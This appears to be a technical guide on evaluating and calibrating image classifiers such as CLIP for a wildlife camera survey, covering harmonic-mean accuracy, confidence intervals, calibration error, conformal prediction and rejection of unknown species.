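An area over all values of γ doesn't tell a team what accuracy to expect, because the program has to run with one value. Most papers report the harmonic mean instead, which Xian and colleagues used in their comparison of methods. If s is the accuracy on seen classes and u the accuracy on unseen classes, it is

H = 2su / (s + u)

If a program scores 80% on seen classes and 20% on unseen ones, the harmonic mean H is 2 × 80 × 20 / 100 = 32%, while the plain average is 50%. H can never be more than twice the lower of the two numbers, so a program can't make up for failing on unseen classes by doing well on seen ones. SynC scored 81.0% on seen classes and 0.4% on unseen ones, which gives a plain average of 40.7% and an H of 0.8%.

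Accuracy over all photographs can hide the failure even more than the plain average does. If 200 of the survey's 100,000 photographs show okapis, a program that correctly identifies 90% of the photographs of other species and never answers "okapi" scores 89.8%.

The harmonic mean also gives a way to choose γ. Le Cacheux, Le Borgne and Crucianu (2018), in *From Classical to Generalized Zero-Shot Learning*, do it without using any picture of a truly unseen class:

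1. Set some of the seen classes aside and treat them as unseen.
2. Train on the remaining classes, keeping back a fifth of their pictures.
3. Test on both groups with all the names allowed, and keep the γ that gives the highest harmonic mean.
4. Train again on all the seen classes, and use that γ in the real test.

They used the same approach to set the strength of the penalty that keeps a model's weights small, because the best value for unseen classes alone reduced accuracy on seen classes too much. Together, the two changes raised the average harmonic mean of eight methods from 28.5% to 42.2% on birds and from 28.2% to 57.1% on animals, without extra data.

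The γ with the best harmonic mean may still be wrong for the survey, since H gives the okapi as much weight as the other 39 species combined. Suppose that at some γ the model recognizes 80% of the 200 okapi photographs and mislabels 0.5% of the other 99,800 as okapis. It then produces 160 correct okapi labels and 499 wrong ones, so about three in four are wrong. That may be acceptable if a person will check every okapi label, but not if the labels go straight into a population estimate.

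### Two numbers called H

Papers on tuning CLIP also report a harmonic mean, but they usually calculate it from two separate tests, one of seen classes with only seen names on the list and one of unseen classes with only unseen names. *Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge* (2025), for example, reports 82.4% on seen classes, 66.6% on unseen classes and an H of 73.7% for CoOp. The program never has to choose between a bongo and an okapi in these tests, so the resulting H can't be compared with the one above.

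*OpenworldAUC* (Hua, Xu et al., 2025) proves that for any model there is a worse one with the same H. For example, two programs could both score 90% on separate lists of seen and unseen classes. On pictures of unseen classes, the first program ranks the right name above every seen name 85% of the time, and the second does so 30% of the time. H is 90% for both, but on a mixed list the second gets at most 30% of those pictures right. Zhou and colleagues found cases where tuning raised H but lowered accuracy on the mixed list, and cases where it did the reverse.

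Hua and colleagues propose a measure very similar to the area under the seen-unseen curve. It has the same probabilistic interpretation, but it works with any method of telling seen pictures from unseen ones, not just a comparison of scores. Unlike accuracy over all pictures, it doesn't change with the share of test pictures that show unseen classes. For the survey, though, the two accuracies on the full list of 40 names are easier to act on.

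Even the separate lists can show some harm. *Improving Zero-Shot Generalization for CLIP with Synthesized Prompts* (2023) reports that tuning with CoOp lowered accuracy on unseen classes by an average of 11% over 11 datasets. In the comparison by Mrabah and colleagues in the last section, CoOp was more accurate than untuned CLIP on unseen classes, at 69.0% against 64.1%. The 2023 result makes it more likely that their 64.1% was too low.

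### Episodes and their error bars

Few-shot papers test with episodes that look like the practice tasks in training, except that the network no longer learns from one episode to the next. A typical test episode picks five classes at random, takes five example pictures and 15 test pictures of each, and measures accuracy on the 75 test pictures. Researchers run several hundred episodes and report the average, with a 95% confidence interval of

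average ± 1.96 · σ / √T

where σ is the standard deviation of accuracy between episodes and T is the number of episodes. With a σ of 10 points, 600 episodes give ±0.8 points and 10,000 episodes give ±0.2, so a paper can shrink its interval just by running the program for longer.

The formula assumes that the episodes are independent, but they usually share pictures. In *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a set of textures with 840 test pictures. Each episode uses 100 pictures, so each picture appears about 70 times on average across 600 episodes. The resulting interval shows how much the average would change with other random episodes from the same 840 pictures, but someone planning to use the method needs to know how much it would change with 840 different pictures.

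When Lafargue and colleagues used each picture in only one episode, they had enough pictures for about eight episodes. The confidence interval for a simple classifier on CLIP embeddings grew from ±0.52 to ±4.50 points, and on aircraft from ±0.85 to ±5.59. Reuse stops being a problem in very large collections, where 600 episodes rarely repeat a picture. On 7.7 million drawings, the usual interval was the wider of the two because its 600 episodes used so little of the data.

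Intervals this wide leave many comparisons between methods undecided. Lafargue and colleagues recommend testing both methods on the same episodes and calculating the interval for the difference in accuracy. An episode that is hard for one method tends to be hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels out in the difference. In one of their examples, two methods' accuracies had a correlation of 0.675. If each accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference has a standard deviation of 8.1 points on shared episodes and 14.1 on separate ones.

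This pairing raised the number of comparisons with a clear winner from 57 to 94 out of 135. Training the whole network on the examples beat methods that need less compute on the same network in 4 of 36 comparisons and lost in 14, though better training settings might have changed that result.

### An unlucky set of examples

A confidence interval describes the average over many draws of examples, but the survey team has only one draw, its five okapi photographs.

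Fu, Cao and Wu (2022), in *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition*, tested a method called LR-DC on 500 episodes, each with five possible classes and one example per class. Average accuracy was 69.0%, with an interval from 68.1% to 69.9%. The worst episode scored 37.3% and the best nearly 100%. The accuracies roughly followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 10 points, so one episode in twenty should fall below about 52%, although the published interval is less than two points wide.

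The method with the best average doesn't always have the best worst case. S2M2_R averaged 3.6 points less than LR-DC, but its worst episode was slightly better, at 37.6%. Negative-Cosine scored 24.3% in its worst episode, where guessing would give 20%. The minimum tends to fall as the number of episodes grows, so Fu and colleagues also report the average of the ten worst.

Not all of this spread comes from the examples. If each episode had the usual 75 test pictures, chance in those pictures would give a σ of about 5 points, which leaves about 9 for everything else. That remainder includes the choice of classes, since five similar dog breeds are harder to tell apart than a dog, a bus and three kinds of fruit. *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2019) proposes plotting accuracy against a measure of each episode's hardness, and found that accuracy fell linearly as hardness rose.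 The survey's classes are fixed and it uses five examples of each instead of one, so its accuracy should vary less between draws than these figures suggest. The team can measure the remaining variation by repeatedly drawing five photographs of a familiar species.

### What a small test set can show

Suppose the rangers find 20 more okapi photographs and the program gets 16 of them right. The measured accuracy is 80%, but the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 58% to 92%. These limits come from the Wilson interval, which works better on small samples than the usual plus-or-minus formula. With p for the share that is right, n for the number of pictures and z = 1.96, the limits are

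( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

A program that makes no errors on n test pictures may still have a true error rate e above zero. The chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is roughly 3/n, so a perfect score on 100 pictures still allows an error rate of about 3%.

| Test pictures | True accuracy if 80% are right | Highest error rate if all are right |
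| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 38% to 96% | 45% |
| 20 | 58% to 92% | 14% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 3% |
| 500 | 76% to 83% | 0.6% |

The calculation treats the pictures as independent. A hundred frames from four okapi visits provide far less information about accuracy than a hundred frames from separate visits, so the real uncertainty may be closer to that in the row for five pictures.

Small samples also make some species look bad by chance. If the program were exactly 80% accurate on each of the 40 species, and the team tested each with 20 pictures, there would be a 73% chance of at least one species scoring 60% or less. The team should retest the worst species on new pictures before changing the program to help it.

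### The form of the question

Multimodal language models' scores can also vary widely with the answer format. Kisel and colleagues tested five of these models on 31,250 ImageNet pictures from 625 classes. In the open format, the model names the pictured object without a list, and a program matches the answer to the class name with the nearest text embedding. In the full-list format, the question contains all 1,000 class names. The last column gives the full-list scores after the same kind of matching for answers that weren't on the list.

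| Model | Open answer | Full list | Full list, with matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 75.4% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 63.9% | 66.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 59.2% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0% | 43.4% | 52.7% |

The fifth model, PaliGemma 2, couldn't accept a prompt long enough to include the full list, and it scored 37.1% with open answers. LLaVA-OneVision beat InternVL3.5 in the open format but scored more than 20 points lower with the full list, partly because 26.8% of LLaVA-OneVision's full-list answers weren't on the list, compared with 0.9% for InternVL3.5. Matching such answers to listed classes recovers some of them, but only a third of GPT-4o's off-list answers were matched to the right class.

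Multiple choice gives the highest scores, but those scores depend on which wrong options are offered. Kisel and colleagues report that replacing random options with easily confused ones lowers scores by 10 to 15 points, although GPT-4o lost only 9 in the test described earlier. Using options with similar names lowered GPT-4o's score by only about 4 points, probably because similar names don't always belong to similar objects. The nearest names to "lens cap" include "swimming cap" and "bottle cap", which are easy to rule out. A fair multiple-choice question about the okapi would include the bongo and other striped or dark hoofed animals as wrong options.

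The answer format and the grouping of pictures also affected accuracy. On a sample of 625 pictures, requiring a class number instead of a name lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 42.6% to 7.7% and GPT-4o's from 74.2% to 70.2%. Sending ten pictures per request made little difference to GPT-4o if the pictures were in random order. If all ten showed the same class, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0%, because the model tended to give every picture in the request the same label. A survey team could easily group pictures this way by accident, since labelled photographs often sit in one folder per species.

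All five models now have successors, so the scores are out of date. GPT-5 was already available at the time, but Kisel and colleagues stayed with GPT-4o because of problems with OpenAI's interface. The tests are easy to repeat, and a team should repeat them before trusting a newer model's published accuracy if it was measured in a format the team won't use.

### When the label is wrong

Kisel and colleagues also had people relabel all 31,250 pictures with every ImageNet class they could see. About 58% of the pictures got one label, 38% got several and 4% got none. In nearly 10%, the new labels did not include the original one. An answer now counted as correct if it matched any of the new labels.

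PaliGemma 2 gained the most from this, 10.8 points, and GPT-4o gained 6.0. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 gained 3 to 4 points. EVA-02, an image model trained on ImageNet's own labels, lost 0.1 points, so its lead over GPT-4o shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. A model trained on those labels can learn the original labellers' habits, including some of their mistakes, and the old test counted those mistakes as correct. On pictures where a single new label contradicted the old one, GPT-4o scored 38.3% and EVA-02 scored 26.8%.

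The gains come partly from corrected labels and partly from more lenient scoring. A picture with several labels has several correct answers, and Kisel and colleagues counted *any* answer as correct on the 4% of pictures with no valid label.

The new labels contain errors too. Annotators rechecked pictures where the new labels contradicted the original label and GPT-4o's answer differed from the new labels. In about half of these cases, they accepted GPT-4o's answer, either alone or alongside the existing labels. They didn't know where each suggestion came from, which reduces the risk that they just trusted the model, but a plausible suggestion can still influence a tired annotator.

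Wild animals are the hardest to label, and the main relabelling left most of them out. For four classes from the weasel family, Kisel and colleagues used an expert's labels for 159 pictures. The original label was right for only 70.4% of them. GPT-4o scored 64.2% against the original labels and 84.3% against the expert's. It found every weasel but only 17.9% of the polecats (5 of 28). Even with so few pictures, its true accuracy on polecats is unlikely to be above about 36%.

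### A test protocol for the survey

The team needs all five okapi photographs as examples, so it has to estimate accuracy on the okapi from other species at first.

1. Choose ten familiar species for picking the settings, including γ, and ten others for the final test. Include species with close lookalikes in both groups.
2. Treat each of the ten test species as new in turn. Set aside 200 of its 300 photographs for testing and divide the other 100 into 20 separate sets of five examples. Keep all frames from one animal's visit together.
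3. Run the program once with each set of five. Keep all 40 names on the list, and mix in held-back photographs of the other species in random order. Use the same sets and test photographs for every method under comparison.
4. For each species, report how many of its photographs the program found and how many of the labels it gave for that species were right, with the counts as well as the percentages. Give the average, the spread and the worst result over the 20 sets.
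5. Ask someone who knows the animals to relabel the errors without seeing the program's answer, along with a random sample of the answers marked as correct. Relabelling only the errors can only raise the score.
6. Once the survey is running, check the first hundred photographs labelled "okapi", and another hundred in which "okapi" came second.

Testing twenty sets for each of ten species takes 200 runs. These finish quickly with prototypes but can take days with methods that tune the network. In that case, the team could use five sets per species, which would still show whether the results vary a lot but will often miss a really bad set.

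## Check whether the model's confidence can be trusted

The survey team won't check all 100,000 labels by hand. It could accept a label when the program gives it, say, 90% or more and send the rest to a person, but this only works if the percentages match how often the labels are correct. The accuracy tests in the last section don't check this, because they only consider which class the program ranked first.

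### Calibration error

A model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Confidence here means the probability of the top class. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

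Here Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m, N is the number of answers in all bins, acc is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf is their average confidence. Suppose the team checks 100 labels and uses three bins:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 60% | 40 | 50% | 22 (55%) | 5 points | 2.0 |
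| 60% to 85% | 30 | 75% | 21 (70%) | 5 points | 1.5 |
| Above 85% | 30 | 95% | 24 (80%) | 15 points | 4.5 |

The ECE is 8.0 points. Average confidence (71%) and accuracy (67%) differ by only 4 points because the model's underconfidence in the first bin partly offsets its overconfidence in the other two. The team planned to accept the labels in the last bin unchecked, but a fifth of them are wrong.

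A low ECE can hide a failure on a rare class, just as overall accuracy can. If a model labelled all 200 okapi photographs wrongly with 95% confidence, its overall ECE would rise by at most about 0.2 points. Calibration error on okapis alone is hard to measure from a small sample. With 20 test pictures, all at 80% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 7 points between confidence and accuracy by chance.

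### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A program that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence doesn't help the team decide which labels to check. Another program might be very poorly calibrated, assigning 99% to all its right answers and 97% to all its wrong ones, yet the team could catch every mistake by checking everything below 98%.

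Failure prediction, this second ability, depends only on whether wrong answers get lower scores than right ones. The common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) also distinguishes failure prediction from detecting unusual pictures, which the next section covers. A blurred okapi, for example, may look unlike anything in the training data and still get the right label.

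Recalibrating a model's probabilities does little to help predict when the model is wrong. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) used the probability of CLIP's top class to predict CLIP's errors on 13 datasets. Recalibration raised the average AUC from 81.8% to 82.0%.

### Before and after tuning

Untuned image-text models are often fairly well calibrated on average. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP's expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 4.3 points across 11 common datasets, ranging from 2.0 on ImageNet to 8.2 on a texture dataset.

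Tuning a model on seen classes can change how far its confidence can be trusted on unseen ones. *M-PFT* (Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues, 2026) compares nine prompt-tuning methods on ten datasets. The table gives results on unseen classes for four of these methods. MaPLe trains prompt vectors for both the image and the text network, and the section on few-shot methods covers the other three.

| Method | CLIP accuracy | CLIP ECE | SigLIP ECE |
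| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 74.9% | 4.65 | 3.22 |
| CoOp | 69.3% | 12.63 | 6.94 |
| MaPLe | 75.6% | 6.18 | 4.66 |
| ProGrad | 74.0% | 4.52 | 3.42 |
| KgCoOp | 74.1% | 3.90 | 3.48 |

CoOp nearly tripled CLIP's calibration error, while KgCoOp slightly reduced it. The effect of tuning depends heavily on the method, so the claim that tuned models are overconfident is too broad. In the accuracy column, untuned CLIP scores 74.9% on unseen classes, more than five points above CoOp. This supports the earlier suspicion that the 64.1% Mrabah and colleagues reported for untuned CLIP was too low.

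*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same averages over 11 datasets, 4.43 for untuned CLIP and 12.45 for CoOp. Without ImageNet, its averages are almost exactly the other paper's 4.65 and 12.63. Both papers therefore seem to use the same measurements, so the agreement is probably not independent confirmation.

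The worst case was aircraft, where CoOp got 24.8% of the unseen aircraft right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 30.4 points. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 55%.

All these tests listed only unseen names, so with all 40 names allowed, the survey program's confidence on okapi photographs could be more or less reliable than confidence was in these tests.

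### Why confidence rises on classes that tuning never touched

CoOp fits its prompt vectors only to pictures of the seen classes. Putting these vectors in front of the unseen class name "okapi" also shifts its text embedding, but training included no okapi pictures that could have corrected the shift.

Ahamed and colleagues calculate how much this can matter. If tuning turns the text embedding of a class by an angle θ, the score of that class can change by at most

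2s · sin(θ/2)

where s is the scale factor from the softmax, about 100 for CLIP. A turn of one degree can therefore move the score by up to 1.7, which is enough to multiply the odds of one class against another by almost six. The real change is usually smaller, because much of the movement is in directions that don't affect a given picture. But it takes very little drift to turn a hesitant answer into a confident one.

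Their experiments support this explanation. When they trained MaPLe with a penalty on the angle, its ECE on unseen classes fell from 6.18 to 4.28. A different penalty, which only pushed the class embeddings away from each other, raised the ECE to 6.80 and lowered accuracy by more than three points. KgCoOp's built-in penalty on drifting prompts is probably why its calibration held up.

On seen classes, both papers report the opposite problem, with confidence below accuracy. Tuning can push the text embeddings of similar classes so close together that the model can't give those classes very different scores. CoOp is probably an exception on seen aircraft, where it had an ECE of 25.7 points and an accuracy of 35.2%. If it had been underconfident throughout, its average confidence would have been below 10%, so overconfidence seems more likely.

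### Adapting to each picture

Some methods adjust the model while it is in use, with no labels at all. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) does this separately for every picture:

1. Make 64 versions of the picture by cropping and distorting it.
2. Classify all of them and keep the tenth with the most concentrated probabilities.
3. Average the probabilities of those versions.
4. Adjust the prompt so that this average becomes more concentrated on a few classes.

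The last step minimises the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. This trains the model to be more confident without checking whether its answer is right. In tests by Liang and colleagues, TPT raised CLIP's average accuracy from 64.0% to 65.2% and its ECE from 4.3 to 11.3 points.

In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the original and adapted models' confidence on pictures where both gave the same answer. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, TPT left the answer unchanged for 83% of the pictures. Accuracy on those pictures can't have changed either, but their average confidence rose by 12.9 points. TPS, a method that shifts the class embeddings, left the answer unchanged for 66% of the pictures, and confidence on those rose by 29.7 points.

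On four variants of ImageNet, TPS raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.2%, but also raised ECE from 5.0 to 28.5 points. The accuracy gain may still be worth having for a team that only needs the labels, but a team that uses the confidence scores to decide which predictions to check should not accept the increase in ECE.

The original model's confidence was reasonable, so one fix is to restore it. For each picture, Jiang and colleagues compare the entropy of the predicted probabilities before and after adaptation. If it has fallen, they flatten the new probabilities until the entropy returns to its original value. This needs no labels and doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. It reduced the ECE of TPS from 28.5 to 8.2 points.

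The fix depends on the original confidence being about right. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, untuned CLIP was underconfident. An adaptation method called DPE happened to correct that, lowering the ECE from 5.1 to 1.7 points, but restoring the old entropy raised the ECE to 5.4.

### Temperature scaling and other corrections

Temperature scaling is the standard way to recalibrate a classifier. It divides every score z by the same number T before the softmax:

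p_c = exp(z_c / T) / Σₖ exp(z_k / T)

A T above 1 lowers confidence, a T below 1 raises it, and the top class stays the same. With T = 2, the confidence in "okapi" in the earlier three-name example drops from 88% to 72%, because the scores of 28, 26 and 20 are halved to 14, 13 and 10. To choose T, the team needs labelled pictures that it didn't use for training, and it takes the value that minimises −Σ log p(right class) over them.

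A new class usually has no labelled pictures for fitting the temperature T, so people fit it on the seen classes and hope it carries over. Sharifdeen and colleagues tested this and two alternatives. Untuned CLIP had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.43 on unseen classes, averaged over 11 datasets.

| Correction | CoOp | MaPLe | KgCoOp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.45 | 5.76 | 3.71 |
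| Temperature scaling | 9.45 | 7.28 | 5.18 |
| Rescaling by distance (DAC) | 7.00 | 4.61 | 4.47 |
| Penalties during tuning | 4.79 | 4.23 | 3.33 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration for CoOp but worsened it for the other two. If a tuned model is underconfident on seen classes, the best T for those classes is below 1, and the same T makes overconfident answers on unseen classes even more confident. Some of the difference may be noise, because the figures probably come from separate training runs. Temperature scaling can't change accuracy, yet MaPLe's accuracy differs between the two rows (75.2% and 74.5%).

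DAC lowers the model's confidence more for unseen classes whose text embeddings lie further from those of the seen classes. It needs only the class names, so the team could apply it to the okapi without any photographs of one. But it can overcorrect a method that is already well calibrated, as it did with KgCoOp. In tests by Ahamed and colleagues, it also raised the ECE of MMRL, a newer tuning method, from 3.72 to 4.95.

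The method in the last row adds two penalties to the training. One keeps the right class's score ahead of the runner-up's by a large margin that varies little between pictures. The other keeps the average and spread of the text embeddings close to those of the untuned model. Penalties gave the lowest errors in the table, but someone who has bought an already tuned model can't use them because they require control over the training. They can also reduce accuracy. In *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, the penalty with the lowest calibration error for TPT brought its accuracy back down to that of untuned CLIP, which removes the reason for adapting the model.

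To get a better T than it would from the species it tuned on, the survey team can leave ten familiar species out of the tuning, as in the last section's tests, and fit T on photographs of those ten with all 40 names on the list. The okapi may still behave differently from the ten, but T will have been fitted on species that were new to the tuned model. The team should also record the untuned model's confidence for every photograph, which takes almost no extra work. A label is a good candidate for a check if the tuned model gives it 95% confidence and the untuned one gives it 30%.

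### Training a second model to find the errors

If the team doesn't need meaningful percentages and only wants the wrong labels to end up at the bottom of the list, the simplest score is still the probability of the top class. Lafon and colleagues found it hard to beat without extra training, but it did worst on satellite images, where CLIP was right only 35.8% of the time. Its AUC there was 64.1%, compared with 80.8% on ImageNet. Two other formulas based on the same probabilities did slightly worse on the satellite images, at 61.0% and 62.4%.

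This is unfortunate because a model that is wrong on two out of three pictures needs error detection much more than one that is nearly always right. The relation isn't strict, since CLIP's accuracy on aircraft was only 18.1% but the AUC was 75.7%. But a team usually doesn't know the model's accuracy on a new class, so it also doesn't know whether the simple score is working.

ViLU, the method that Lafon and colleagues propose, trains a small second network to predict whether CLIP's answer is wrong. Its input has three parts:

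- the embedding of the picture;
- the text embedding of the class that CLIP chose;
- a mixture of the text embeddings of all the classes on the list, weighted by their relevance to the picture.

The mixture gives the network information about which other answers were plausible. The label "bongo" is more likely to be wrong when "okapi" is also on the list of candidate species than when the alternatives are elephants and leopards. The list can be any length, so adding a species doesn't require a new network.

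On ImageNet, ViLU raised the AUC from 80.8% to 89.5%. Lafon and colleagues also report the false alarm rate, which is the share of right answers that a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the wrong ones. Averaged over the 13 datasets, this rate fell from about 71% to 30%, so a person would have far fewer correct labels to recheck.

ViLU got these results after training on labelled pictures from each dataset, and a new class has no such pictures. On ImageNet, 2.5% of the training data was enough to beat the simple score, but that is still around 30,000 pictures. When Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on web captions instead and tested it on 12 datasets it hadn't trained on, its average false alarm rate was 68.6%, against 70.5% for the simple score. ViLU did worse on four of the 12 according to the paper's table, including cars (84.1% against 73.4%), although the paper's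 text says it did better on all of them. So most of the advantage depends on having labelled errors from the task itself.

Ma and colleagues report a newer predictor with the same dependence, since they trained it on errors from the same three datasets they used for testing. It splits CLIP's internal representation of a picture into 49,152 features, many of which correspond to something a person can recognise, and predicts errors from the 300 most active ones. It reached an AUC of 81.4% on ImageNet, which isn't comparable with ViLU's 89.5% because Ma and colleagues also included blurred pictures and pictures altered to fool the model. Its advantage is that a person can look at the features. When CLIP was wrong, features specific to one class tended to be weaker, and ambiguous or style-related ones stronger.

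The survey's 11,700 labelled photographs of familiar species may be enough to train such a network. But the network would learn only from mistakes on those species, so the team would have to leave some species out of the training to see whether it also detects mistakes on new ones.

### Returning a set of classes

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. Instead of one label with a percentage, it returns a set of labels, such as "okapi or bongo", and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The model can be badly calibrated and the guarantee still holds. Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, applied it to CLIP. The basic version needs some labelled calibration pictures that played no part in training, and works like this:

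1. Choose the error rate α that you can accept, for instance 10%.
2. Run the model on the N calibration pictures and give each a score that is high when the model did badly. The simplest is 1 minus the probability of the right class.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new picture, compute the score that each class would get if it were the right one, and return all the classes whose score is at or below the threshold.

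With 99 calibration pictures and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.93, the set for a new picture contains every class with a probability of at least 7%. If a photograph gets 55% for the okapi, 30% for the bongo, 8% for the forest buffalo and less than 4% for everything else, the set is okapi, bongo and forest buffalo.

To see why this works, add the new picture's own score to the 99 others. If the new picture comes from the same source as the calibration pictures, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. It has one of the lowest 90 ranks with a probability of 90%, and in those cases the right class is in the set. The argument needs only that the pictures are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. (The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets.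 With any particular 99 pictures, the true rate varies around it with a standard deviation of about 3 points.)

A weak model needs larger sets to meet the guarantee. The table gives averages over 15 datasets at an error rate of 10%. The class gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between the coverage rate for a single class and the guaranteed 90%.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Sets with the right class | Classes per set | Class gap |
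| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 90.0% | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 63.8% | 89.9% | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 with APS | 63.8% | 90.0% | 9.9 | 8.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 with Conf-OT | 66.7% | 90.0% | 4.4 | 9.5 |

Lowering the permitted error to 5% raised the average set size for ViT-B/16 from 5.5 to 10.2 classes. APS uses a different score, the sum of the probabilities from the top class downwards. Its sets are larger, but the rate varies less between classes.

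Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues propose Conf-OT, which adjusts the probabilities for the calibration and test pictures together until each class has the same share of the total as it has among the calibration labels. This made the sets a fifth smaller. But it would be a bad choice for the okapi, because a class with no calibration pictures has a share of zero, so the adjustment would remove "okapi" from every set.

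### Why the guarantee doesn't cover the okapi

The class gap in the table is around 10 points, even though the overall rate is almost exactly 90%. The guarantee applies to the average over all pictures, so the sets can include the correct class nearly always for some classes and much less often for others. As with the ECE, failing on every okapi photograph would change the overall rate by at most 0.2 points.

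If the calibration pictures contain no okapis, okapi photographs don't come from the same source, so the argument about ranks doesn't apply to them. The model may give okapis much lower probabilities than the familiar species, and a threshold fitted on leopards and elephants doesn't account for that. The argument also fails if the team calibrates on 300 photographs of each species from earlier surveys, then uses the threshold in a forest where half the pictures show one common antelope. Calibrating on a random sample of the new survey's photographs, labelled by a person, would be much safer.

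The team could set a separate threshold for the okapi, using only okapi photographs. With five photographs and a target error rate of 10%, the threshold would be the score at position ⌈6 × 0.9⌉ = 6, but there are only five scores. The team could then guarantee the error rate only by including "okapi" in every set, which would make the label uninformative. They need at least nine photographs to avoid this, and with exactly nine, the threshold is the highest score.

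These nine can't include the five photographs that the program uses as examples. A model usually does better on pictures it has learned from, so the scores for those five would be too low. That would make the threshold too strict and leave the okapi out of more sets than the guarantee allows. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues warn against this reuse for CLIP in general. The survey would therefore need at least 14 okapi photographs, preferably from 14 separate visits, before any guarantee could apply to okapis in particular.

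## Reject images that belong to none of the listed classes

Suppose one of the survey's cameras photographs a water chevrotain, a small hoofed animal that isn't on the list of 40 species. The program will still give the photograph one of the 40 names. A class that appears when the program is in use but isn't on the list is an unknown class. The okapi is unseen but not unknown, because its name is on the list. The chevrotain is unknown because its name isn't on the list, even if the model's pre-training data contained a thousand pictures of it.

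CLIP can compare a picture with any phrase, but it only uses the phrases somebody has supplied, so a class is still unknown if its name isn't among them. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines unknown classes as those missing from the list of names in use, whereas older definitions used the list of training classes.

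The softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the listed names, leaving none for "something else". In the earlier three-name example, the model labeled the okapi photograph "okapi" at 88%. With "okapi" left off the list, it labeled the photograph "zebra" at 99.8%, because "zebra" had a similarity of 0.26 and the only other name, "horse", had 0.20. If the team accepts every label at 90% or above, it will accept this wrong label, but it would have sent the correct one to a person for checking.

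Papers call this problem open-set recognition or out-of-distribution detection. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the second term is broader because it also covers new kinds of picture. The survey should reject a chevrotain but accept a leopard photographed in unusual light.

### A threshold and two ways to judge it

The simplest remedy is to accept the most probable class only if its probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise to answer "unknown". *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (2023) describes this rule for CLIP. Many other methods apply a threshold to a different score.

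AUROC is the probability that a random picture of a known class scores higher than a random picture of an unknown one. It is the same measure as the last section's AUC, which compared right and wrong answers instead.

The false positive rate at 95% recall describes a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of the pictures of known classes. The rate is the share of unknown pictures that this threshold also accepts, so lower is better. (Some papers swap the roles and report how many known pictures the program rejects when it catches 95% of the unknown ones.)

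Neither measure changes with the number of unknowns, but the number of mistakes does. The table shows how a program with a false positive rate of 40% would handle 1,000 photographs.

| Unknown pictures | Known pictures accepted | Unknown pictures accepted | Unknowns among all accepted | Unknowns among all rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 941 | 4 | 0.4% | 11% |
| 50 | 903 | 20 | 2% | 39% |
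| 200 | 760 | 80 | 10% | 75% |
| 500 | 475 | 200 | 30% | 92% |

With 50 unknowns, the program accepts 20, which hardly affects the survey, but with 500 it accepts 200, and these alone make almost a third of the accepted labels wrong. The team can't determine the share of unknowns from the program's output, so it has to estimate it by labeling a random sample of photographs by hand.

### How often image-text models accept an unknown

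Miller and colleagues tested six image-text models on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. They ran every picture twice, once with all 1,000 names on the list and once with the right name removed, so every answer in the second run was wrong. They then looked for a threshold that would keep the correct answers from the first run and reject the errors from the second.

At the threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers, only 46% to 58% of the answers the models accepted were correct, even with the best score for each model. These figures exclude known pictures that the models mislabelled. The counts imply that CLIP accepted about 34,000 of the 50,000 unknown pictures, a false positive rate of almost 70%. A stricter threshold can make 95% of the accepted answers correct, but it discards about 89% of the correct answers for the best of the six models and about 97% for CLIP.

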